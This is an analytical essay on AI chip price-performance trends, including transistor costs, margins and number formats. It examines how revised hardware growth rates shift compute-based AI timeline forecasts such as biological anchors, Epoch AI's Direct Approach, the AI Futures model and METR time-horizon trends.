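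The price of AI services is not a simple substitute for the price of chips either. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that posted prices for the same models fell by about 10 percent a year, while prices adjusted for model quality fell by about 52 percent. The cost per completed task stopped falling because newer models used more tokens.

### Transistors that have stopped getting cheaper

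Manufacturing costs have followed a different trend from chip prices. In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, Bajarin (2026) estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make on TSMC's N5 process and will cost about $11 on A16. He estimates that the cost stayed nearly flat through N3E and rises from N2 onward. His model is proprietary and partly based on guesses, and A16 is not yet in volume production. Bajarin is more confident in the direction of the trend than in the dollar amounts, and his range for A16 runs from the high single digits to the low teens.

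In *Moore's Law broken?*, Hutcheson calculates that inflation of 4 percent a year raises costs by 8.2 percent over two years, so if density grows by only 7 percent in that time, each transistor costs about 1 percent more. After adjusting for inflation, however, each transistor would be about 6.5 percent cheaper. The real cost rises only if wafer prices rise faster than other prices, which Hutcheson also expects because each new process adds manufacturing steps.

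These costs allow a rough check of the forecast from the transistor-price series that ended around 2005. The forecast's 95 percent interval ran from a 16-fold to a 1,400-fold fall after ten years, and from a 630-fold to a 770,000-fold fall after twenty. Moore's figure from the early 2000s, one five-millionth of a dollar per transistor, is $200 per billion transistors. Bajarin's N5 figure is 37 times lower, or about 66 times lower after adjusting for inflation to 2025. The inflation-adjusted fall is about a tenth of the smallest fall in the 20-year interval, even though the comparison starts a few years before the forecast. If transistors cost no less in 2015 than they did on N5, the ten-year fall was at most about 50-fold, which is well below the central forecast of 148-fold but possibly inside the interval.

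The check shows that the original series, an average that included memory chips, was the wrong one for forecasting the cost of logic in AI chips. It doesn't refute the original forecast, because flash memory has since become cheap enough per transistor to pull the average down.

### Why speed per dollar can still rise

Speed per dollar depends on more than the cost of making a transistor:

speed / price = (speed / transistors) × (transistors / manufacturing cost) × (manufacturing cost / price)

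The H100 has 80 billion transistors and the GB300 has 208 billion, or 2.6 times as many. The GB300 is 2.5 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so speed per transistor hardly changed. Both chips use variants of the N5 process, so the cost per transistor probably hardly changed either. This comparison does not yet include the higher costs at N2 and A16.

Most of the gain must therefore have come from the last factor. The GB300 has about 3.4 times the H100's adjusted speed and 2.3 times its speed per dollar, so it must cost roughly 1.5 times as much. Its price per transistor is about 40 percent lower. In 8-bit arithmetic, speed per dollar rose only about 1.7-fold, and the rest of the recorded gain came from the GB300's unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic.

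Rising transistor costs have little effect on such expensive chips. The GB300's 208 billion transistors cost about $1,100 to make at $5.40 per billion, and would cost about $2,300 at $11. If the chip sells for around $39,000, as an H100 price of $26,000 would imply, the increase adds 3 percent to the price. Bajarin puts gross margins on AI GPUs at about 75 percent, so manufacturing accounts for about a quarter of revenue, and much of that goes to memory and packaging. Packaging and stacked memory, not logic dies, limited the supply of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

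### Gains that run out

The sources of higher speed per dollar differ in how much further they can go.

| Source of gain | Evidence on its size | Room for more |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 1.6× from 16 to 8 bits, 1.4× from 8 to 4 | two more halvings at most |
| Tensor cores | about 5× over ordinary 32-bit arithmetic | mostly a one-time gain |
| Larger groups of chips | 1.9× on agentic inference | repeatable, with smaller returns |
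| Lower margins | a 75% margin leaves price at 4× cost | 4× at most |
| Buyers switching to cheaper chips | TPU v6e is 2.5× the 2025 average | 2.5× at most |
| Denser transistors | about 1.5× from N5 to N2 | repeatable, but slow |

The gains for number formats and tensor cores are averages from Epoch AI's 2023 data. They come from different sets of chips, so the ratios between them are approximate. The 5-fold gain also includes some benefit from a shorter 19-bit format. Introducing tensor cores gives a one-time gain, although manufacturers can still enlarge them.

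Manufacturers can repeat only part of the gain from packaging. They can keep joining dies, but each die adds to the price, so speed per dollar improves only to the extent that shorter connections save time and energy. The limits on margins and switching also overlap, because the TPU looks cheap partly because its price doesn't include Nvidia's margin. Multiplying 4 by 2.5 would therefore count some of the same saving twice.

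Growth of 49 percent a year for ten years would amount to a 54-fold gain. A fall in gross margin from 75 to 50 percent would halve prices, leaving a factor of 27 to come from more speed per transistor and from cheaper transistors, memory and packaging. The move from the H100 to the GB300 brought almost no gain in 8-bit speed per transistor, and transistor costs are now flat or rising. These sources therefore seem unlikely to supply a 27-fold gain in a decade.

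Trends in raw speed support a lower rate, though they ignore price. When Epoch AI introduced its hardware database, it put growth in raw operations per second at around 20 percent a year, with further gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats. At a constant 16 bits, it found growth of 36 percent a year. Over ten years, these rates give 6-fold and 22-fold growth. For the next two or three years, 49 percent is a reasonable central estimate with a wide interval, since there is still room to cut margins and improve designs. For a decade, a rate nearer the older 37 percent is easier to defend, and even that assumes that designers keep finding improvements.

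### Cannell's forecast of operations per joule

How well a published energy forecast has done also depends on the choice of number format. Commenting on Veedrac's 2021 essay, the AI researcher Jacob Cannell gave a 65 percent chance that ordinary GPUs and similar chips would perform about ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10 percent chance of a hundredfold gain.

Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip at the time, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 400 watts, or 0.78 trillion per joule. The B200 reaches 2,250 trillion at 1,000 watts, or 2.25 trillion per joule, which is 2.9 times as efficient. The ratio is the same in 8-bit arithmetic. This gain fits the three-year doubling time for energy efficiency that Epoch AI found for AI chips. If efficiency keeps doubling at that rate from the B200's level in early 2025, it will be about 7 times the A100's by the end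 of 2028. With an illustrative volatility of 0.20, the chance of reaching 10 times the A100's efficiency by then is between 20 and 30 percent, so Cannell's 65 percent looks too high.

The conclusion reverses if we count operations on shorter numbers. The B200 performs 9 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, 11.5 times the A100's 16-bit figure, so by this measure the tenfold gain arrived about four years early. Useful work per megawatt improved even more in Nvidia's own test. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that a GB300 system supported 61,400 AI agents per megawatt, compared with 2,600 for an older H200 system.

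The Brier score, a standard penalty for probability forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Cannell's score will be 0.12 if the tenfold gain counts as having happened and 0.42 if not, while a forecast of 50 percent would score 0.25 either way. He didn't specify a number format for the operations, so whether he beats that baseline depends on which format is used.

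## Carrying a refitted hardware trend into AI timelines

Many forecasts of AI progress depend on how much computing developers can afford. If speed per dollar grows by 49 percent a year instead of 37, most of the forecast dates for advanced AI move earlier by only weeks, because better chips supply a small part of the growth in computing used to train AI. The hardware rate matters much more if companies stop increasing their spending.

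### From growth rates to a date

A timeline model estimates when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Compute-based models start from the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the largest training run. Developers can raise this total by spending more or by buying chips with more speed per dollar. Better algorithms also help, because they reach the same performance with fewer operations. Modellers combine all three in a quantity called effective compute:

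effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

If algorithms become three times as efficient, for example, a run of 10²⁶ operations counts as 3 × 10²⁶. The forecaster then assumes a requirement, which is the effective compute that would produce the stated level of capability. The forecast date is when effective compute reaches it. Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add when the forecaster measures them in orders of magnitude:

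years = gap in OOM / (sum of the yearly rates in OOM)

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of the most advanced language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM). If speed per dollar grows by 37 percent a year, hardware accounts for 0.14 OOM of that growth and higher spending for the other 0.56. If algorithms add another 0.5 OOM a year, roughly a threefold gain, effective compute grows by 1.2 OOM a year and closes a 6-OOM gap in 5 years. If speed per dollar instead grows by 49 percent a year, hardware contributes 0.17 OOM, the total rises to 1.23, and the gap closes in 4.88 years, about six weeks sooner.

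Even six weeks may be too much. The example holds spending growth at 0.56 while hardware improves faster, but the total of 0.7 comes from estimates for the training runs themselves. That total stays the same if hardware supplied more of it than people thought, so spending must have supplied less. Epoch AI's figure for growth in training costs, 3.5-fold a year, is not precise enough to test this, because multiplying it by 1.37 gives 4.8 and by 1.49 gives 5.2, both of which round to 5.

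The difference becomes important when the other sources of growth dry up. The table shows how long a 3-OOM gap takes to close.

| What keeps growing | Hardware at 0.14 | Hardware at 0.17 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, hardware and algorithms | 2.5 years | 2.4 years | 3 weeks |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.7 years | 4.5 years | 2.5 months |
| Hardware, and algorithms at half their old rate | 7.7 years | 7.1 years | 7 months |
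| Hardware alone | 21 years | 18 years | 3.8 years |

An extra 0.03 OOM a year is 2.5 percent of total growth when the total is 1.2 OOM a year, but 21 percent when it is 0.14. Refitting the hardware trend therefore matters mostly for late dates, when total growth is slower.

A forecast can also combine fast and slow periods. Suppose the gap is 9 OOM, and growth in spending and algorithms stops after five years, leaving only hardware progress. At the lower hardware rate, the first five years close 6 OOM and the remaining 3 OOM take another 21.4 years, for a total of 26.4 years. At the higher rate, the first five years close 6.15 OOM and the rest takes 16.8 years, for a total of 21.8 years. The refit therefore changes the date by 4.6 years for a 9-OOM gap, compared with six weeks for a 6-OOM gap.

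Forecasters also need to check what a published "hardware" rate measures. In one breakdown, Epoch AI attributed the yearly growth in training compute to chips 1.41 times as fast, 1.69 times as many chips and training runs 1.53 times as long. The 1.41 figure measures chip speed, not price-performance. Training runs also can't keep getting longer at that pace, because a three-month run would become a two-year run after five years. When runs stop getting longer, yearly growth in training compute will fall by about 0.18 OOM, six times as much as the hardware refit adds.

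### Simulating uncertain rates

All these rates are estimates, and nobody knows the requirement, so a forecaster should simulate many possible futures:

1. Draw a requirement, a growth rate for each input, and a date or level at which spending stops growing.
2. Keep these values for the whole run, and add a random shock to each year's growth.
3. Record the first year in which effective compute exceeds the requirement, if there is one.
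4. Repeat this thousands of times, and report the share of all runs that have reached the requirement by each year.

The second step goes wrong if the simulation draws a new hardware rate every year. Suppose the rate has a standard deviation of 0.04 OOM a year because the forecaster doesn't know its true value. The resulting uncertainty in the forecast grows in proportion to time, as it does with an uncertain drift in a random walk, and reaches 0.8 OOM after 20 years. With a new draw every year, high draws partly cancel low ones, and the standard deviation after 20 years is only 0.04 × √20, or 0.18 OOM. The 95 percent interval then extends a factor of 2.2 either way instead of 37.

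Drawing new rates every year mainly makes late dates look too unlikely. In an illustrative example, the 6-OOM gap has a standard deviation of 2 OOM, and the yearly rates have standard deviations of 0.15 for spending, 0.04 for hardware and 0.20 for algorithms. For simplicity, the example leaves out yearly shocks and limits on spending. After ten years, about 3 percent of runs have not reached the requirement if each run draws its rates once, compared with only 0.3 percent if it draws new rates every year.

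The inputs may also be correlated. If investors lose interest in AI, for instance, developers will have less money for both chips and research on algorithms. If the three rates in the example always rise and fall together, the share of runs that take more than ten years increases from 3 percent to about 9 percent.

In the simulated example, better data on the requirement would help the five-year forecast most, because the requirement accounts for about 71 percent of the variance at that point. The hardware rate accounts for less than 1 percent. If only hardware keeps improving, its rate accounts for about 14 percent of the variance after 20 years.

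### Biological anchors

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a draft report that forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, she estimated how much computing this would require using six biological comparisons, or "anchors". The lowest, about 10²⁸ operations, is based on the computing a human brain does between birth and age 32. The highest, about 10⁴¹, is based on the computing done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. The others combine the brain's processing speed with estimates of how much training data a machine would need.

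Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years (0.12 OOM a year) and level off after falling by 6 OOM, which would take 50 years. From 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy. Algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years. These rates add up to about 0.39 OOM a year. Hardware accounts for almost a third of that, compared with an eighth in the example above, so Cotra's model is more sensitive to a hardware refit than a model with today's growth rates.

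*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objected that halving every 2.5 years for 50 years was too fast, and that a slower rate would make the dates later and more uncertain. For example, a halving time of 3.5 years would reduce effective compute by 0.93 OOM in 2052, the model's median date. Spending would have reached its limit by then, so making up the difference would take about four more years.

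Forecasters with good track records also expected slower progress than Cotra did. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her assumptions with answers from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median answers implied that the price of computing would halve every 4.1 years between 2024 and 2050. Both forecasts have been too slow so far, since Epoch AI's recent estimates show speed per dollar doubling every 1.7 to 2.2 years. The tournament forecast could still prove right by 2050 if the current sources of growth run out.

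By 2022 Cotra had moved her median from 2050 to about 2040, partly because she decided that the starting level of her hardware trend, operations per dollar in 2020, had been nearly ten times too low. She kept the 2.5-year halving time for the cost of computing. At 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, the correction brings the forecast forward by about two and a half years, a quarter of the shift. Cotra considered other reasons more important, above all that AI could transform the world once it automated AI research, which should take less computing than automating all of science.

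The main error in the 2020 forecast was its assumption about algorithmic progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post-mortem in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, concludes that the assumptions about hardware and spending were close. But Cotra assumed that algorithms would become 30 percent more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200 percent, an error of 0.36 OOM a year. The error in the hardware rate was between 0.02 and 0.05 OOM a year, depending on which of Epoch AI's estimates is right.

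The post-mortem also cites Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. He thought the model was overconfident because Cotra entered inputs such as the price halving time as "static singular values rather than distributions". A range for algorithmic progress would have given more weight to early dates.

Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model in 2023 to let AI speed up research, and John Crox updated Davidson's version in 2025 with Epoch AI's data. The update moved the date from 2040 to 2030. The new growth rates alone moved it to late 2034, and a higher estimate of how much research AI could already automate accounted for the rest, although the post-mortem attributes the 2030 date to the growth rates.

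### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

Epoch AI published a model in 2023 that estimates the training requirement without relying on biology. Its Direct Approach uses a scaling law, a formula for how a language model's prediction errors shrink with more training, to estimate how much training would make a model's writing hard to distinguish from a human expert's over roughly the length of a scientific paper. Epoch AI considers the result a soft upper bound because developers may find a more efficient method than imitating people. It therefore shifted the distribution towards lower values.

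The hardware forecast starts from Epoch AI's earlier projection of GPU speed, which levels off at physical limits. It then adds gains from more specialised chips, typically 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, up to a total of 250-fold. Rebuilding the model from the appendix requires correcting the formula for this cap, which takes the larger of the growing gain and the 250-fold limit instead of the smaller.

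Epoch AI also assumed that companies keep chips longer when progress slows. Under this assumption, they use a GPU for three years if speeds rise by 30 percent a year, and for 12 years if speeds stop rising. A halt in hardware progress therefore quadruples the computing that each dollar buys. This overstates the gain from keeping chips longer, because the calculation counts only the purchase price and leaves out the cost of electricity for the extra nine years.

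Each run of the simulation draws one growth rate per input and keeps it, so the uncertainty doesn't average out over time. The median date for transformative AI was 2029, with an 80 percent interval from 2025 to 2084. The probability was 57 percent by 2030, 85 percent by 2050 and 91 percent by 2100. It rises only six points after 2050, probably because most of the runs that haven't produced transformative AI by then have already reached their limits on hardware, spending or algorithms. A refit that raised the hardware limit could therefore matter more to those runs than one that only raised the growth rate.

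None of the revisions Epoch AI lists came from hardware. In October 2023 it changed the ranges for growth in spending and algorithms, and other revisions concerned the requirement or fixed bugs. In January 2024 it also began counting runs that did not reach transformative AI by 2100 in its reported results. Leaving them out had made every date look more likely than the model implied.

### The AI Futures model

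*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) bases its requirement on measurements of AI systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks it can complete, based on how long skilled people need for them. The modellers extend the trend in time horizons as effective compute grows, until AI can do all the coding at a leading AI company.

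Their previous model had accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The scenario's *Compute Forecast* projected that speed per unit of chip area would grow 1.35-fold a year, chip production 1.65-fold and the leading company's share of computing 1.5-fold. Together, these rates mean the leading company's computing would grow 3.3-fold a year, or 0.52 OOM, of which 0.13 comes from better chips.

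With median settings, the forecast for a "superhuman coder" moved from January 2027 in the previous model to December 2031 in the new one. About two of the five years come from a smaller speedup from AI that helps with research. New settings, mostly for the trend in time horizons, add about one year, and counting the computing needed for experiments adds another. The last year comes from slower projected growth in the leading company's computing and staff. Because computing also depends on spending, hardware can account for only part of that year, or less than a fifth of the total revision.

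### What happens when spending stops growing

Spending is the least sustainable source of growth. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) compared the largest training systems of 2022 and 2026. The 2022 system had about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and the 2026 system was to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips. The 2026 system would be about 160 times as fast, which is growth of 3.55-fold a year over four years.

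The cost of the largest system was growing 2.35-fold a year, which would bring it to $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought companies could not pay that much unless AI had become much more capable by then. Once spending levels off, only price-performance keeps growing, at about 1.4-fold a year. The largest system would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take more than 22 years.

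The first part of this forecast has held up. Nesov's system for 2026 is equivalent to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI puts the largest known data centre in November 2026 at 1.5 million. His system for 2028 would need about 15 million, but the largest planned site on Epoch AI's list, Meta's Hyperion, should have 3.7 million by January 2028. That implies growth of about 2.2-fold per year from November 2026, so the slowdown may start earlier than Nesov expected, unless companies have larger unannounced plans.

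Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes a gentler slowdown. In its central scenario, the largest training cluster costs $200 billion in 2030, and spending then grows by 20 percent a year, which still adds 0.08 OOM a year. Without algorithmic progress, closing a 3-OOM gap would take 13.7 years if speed per dollar grows by 37 percent a year and 12 years if it grows by 49 percent. Over five years, the choice between those two rates changes the compute a given budget buys by only 1.5-fold. The paper's other scenarios put the cost of the cluster in 2030 at $30 billion and $1 trillion, a 33-fold range.

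Commenters on Nesov's article thought he had overstated the slowdown. One argued that Nvidia would lose most of its profit margin, which would make data centres 30 to 60 percent cheaper. Nesov replied that removing 60 percent of the cost would save only 2.8 years out of about 22, because margins can disappear only once. Another commenter expected manufacturers to keep expanding chip production 1.3-fold a year and improving the chips 1.2-fold, for total growth of 1.56-fold a year. Nesov later accepted that the largest companies' budgets would probably keep growing slowly, which moved his date for the second 2,000-fold increase from 2050 to about 2045.

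The debate also depended on how long hardware can keep improving. The commenter who expected 1.56-fold growth estimated that transistor density had grown about 1.25-fold a year. Up to 2045, they expected density to grow 1.1- to 1.2-fold a year and speed per unit of chip area to grow 1.25-fold. They also expected lower margins and cheaper manufacturing to let each dollar buy about 1.1 times as much chip area each year. Multiplying 1.25 by 1.1 gives price-performance growth of about 1.4-fold a year, the same as Nesov's rate.

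The refitted density trend, with a doubling every 4.7 years, gives growth of 1.16-fold a year, which is within the commenter's range for density. A forecaster who extends the past rate of 1.25-fold a year to 2045 assumes a doubling every 3.1 years, just outside the refit's 80 percent interval. Over 20 years, density would rise 87-fold at the past rate but 20-fold at the refitted one. Designers would need to get more than four times as much speed from each transistor to turn a 20-fold rise in density into an 87-fold rise in speed per unit of area. Between Nvidia's H100 and its GB300, speed per transistor in 8-bit arithmetic barely rose.

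The assumption about cost is harder to defend, because wafer costs are rising. The table shows how long a 2,000-fold increase takes under different assumptions. The last two rows assume that speed per transistor stays the same.

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Years to grow 2,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly growing budgets or chip production | 1.56× | 17 |
| Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of price-performance | 1.49× | 19 |
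| Nesov's rate | 1.40× | 23 |
| Epoch AI's previous estimate | 1.37× | 24 |
| Refitted density, with 1.1× more area per dollar | 1.28× | 31 |
| Refitted density, with a single fourfold price cut | 1.16× after the cut | 42 |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, since speed per dollar has recently grown much faster than density. But part of that extra growth came from shorter number formats, and that source will run out well before 2045. A forecaster who relies on hardware alone for the 2030s and 2040s should therefore put a substantial probability on growth below 1.4-fold a year.

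A stop in spending growth could also slow hardware progress, because research budgets depend on chip sales and will level off if sales do. Another commenter thought that gains might then fall almost to zero. Nesov replied that advances in chipmaking take many years to arrive, so the current surge in investment may still produce gains in the 2030s. Zero is too pessimistic if research budgets hold steady, since in the simple research model based on Bloom and colleagues' data, a constant number of researchers still raises density, but more and more slowly. A forecaster can represent this in a simulation by using a lower hardware rate in runs where spending stops growing early.

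One commenter expected AI progress to slow two or three years after spending does, because developers need time to learn how to use larger systems and can still improve algorithms with the computers they have. If spending levelled off in 2029, progress would then become obviously slower around 2031 or 2032.

### Measured capabilities instead of chips

Many forecasters now pay more attention to what AI systems can do than to the chips that trained them. METR found in 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A forecaster can extend that trend without knowing chip prices or the brain's computing power. The AI Futures modellers consider such measurements better evidence about the requirement than biological anchors are.

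This objection to starting from hardware is strong for near dates. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours. At that rate, they will reach a working month of about 167 hours in less than ten months. No plausible refit of chip prices would change that date noticeably. The shape of the capability trend matters far more. One of the AI Futures modellers found that replacing an accelerating curve with a plain exponential delayed the forecast date for the full automation of coding by five years.

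One argument is that AI capabilities have grown steadily partly because computing has. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which the time horizon depends on effective compute, and better algorithms come from experiments that also need computing. In their model, if computing grows at a constant rate, so do algorithmic efficiency and the time horizon. If growth in computing halves, growth in the time horizon eventually halves too.

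Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. On a logarithmic scale, the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training compute, with similar slopes in both families. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers did not consider the evidence decisive.

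When the model is applied to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows around 2028, AI would reach a 50 percent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. An 80 percent success rate would be delayed by seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the growth needed to reach them falls in the slow period.

METR's newer measurements make these dates outdated and weaken the forecasting model. The time horizon now doubles almost twice as fast as it did from 2019 to 2025, but Epoch AI still gives a single growth rate of fivefold a year for training compute since 2020. Something other than faster growth in compute must have caused the acceleration. Epoch AI's index of general capabilities has also risen faster since the September 2024 release of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The forecasting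 model also assumes that AI cannot speed up its own development without more compute. If AI does so before hardware progress slows, the slowdown may hardly matter.

If algorithmic progress depends on computing for experiments, it continues as long as hardware improves, and the gap closes sooner than in the earlier calculation, which assumed that algorithmic progress stopped. In the example with rates of 0.7 OOM a year for training compute and 0.5 for algorithms, each OOM of computing brings about 0.7 OOM of algorithmic progress. If only hardware keeps improving, at 0.14 OOM a year, effective compute grows by 0.24 OOM a year, and a 3-OOM gap takes 12.5 years to close instead of 21. With hardware improving at 0.17 OOM a year, it takes 10.3 years. The refit therefore brings the date forward by 2.2 years, compared with 3.8 in the earlier calculation. That is still far more than when spending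 keeps growing, where the refit brings it forward by only a few weeks.
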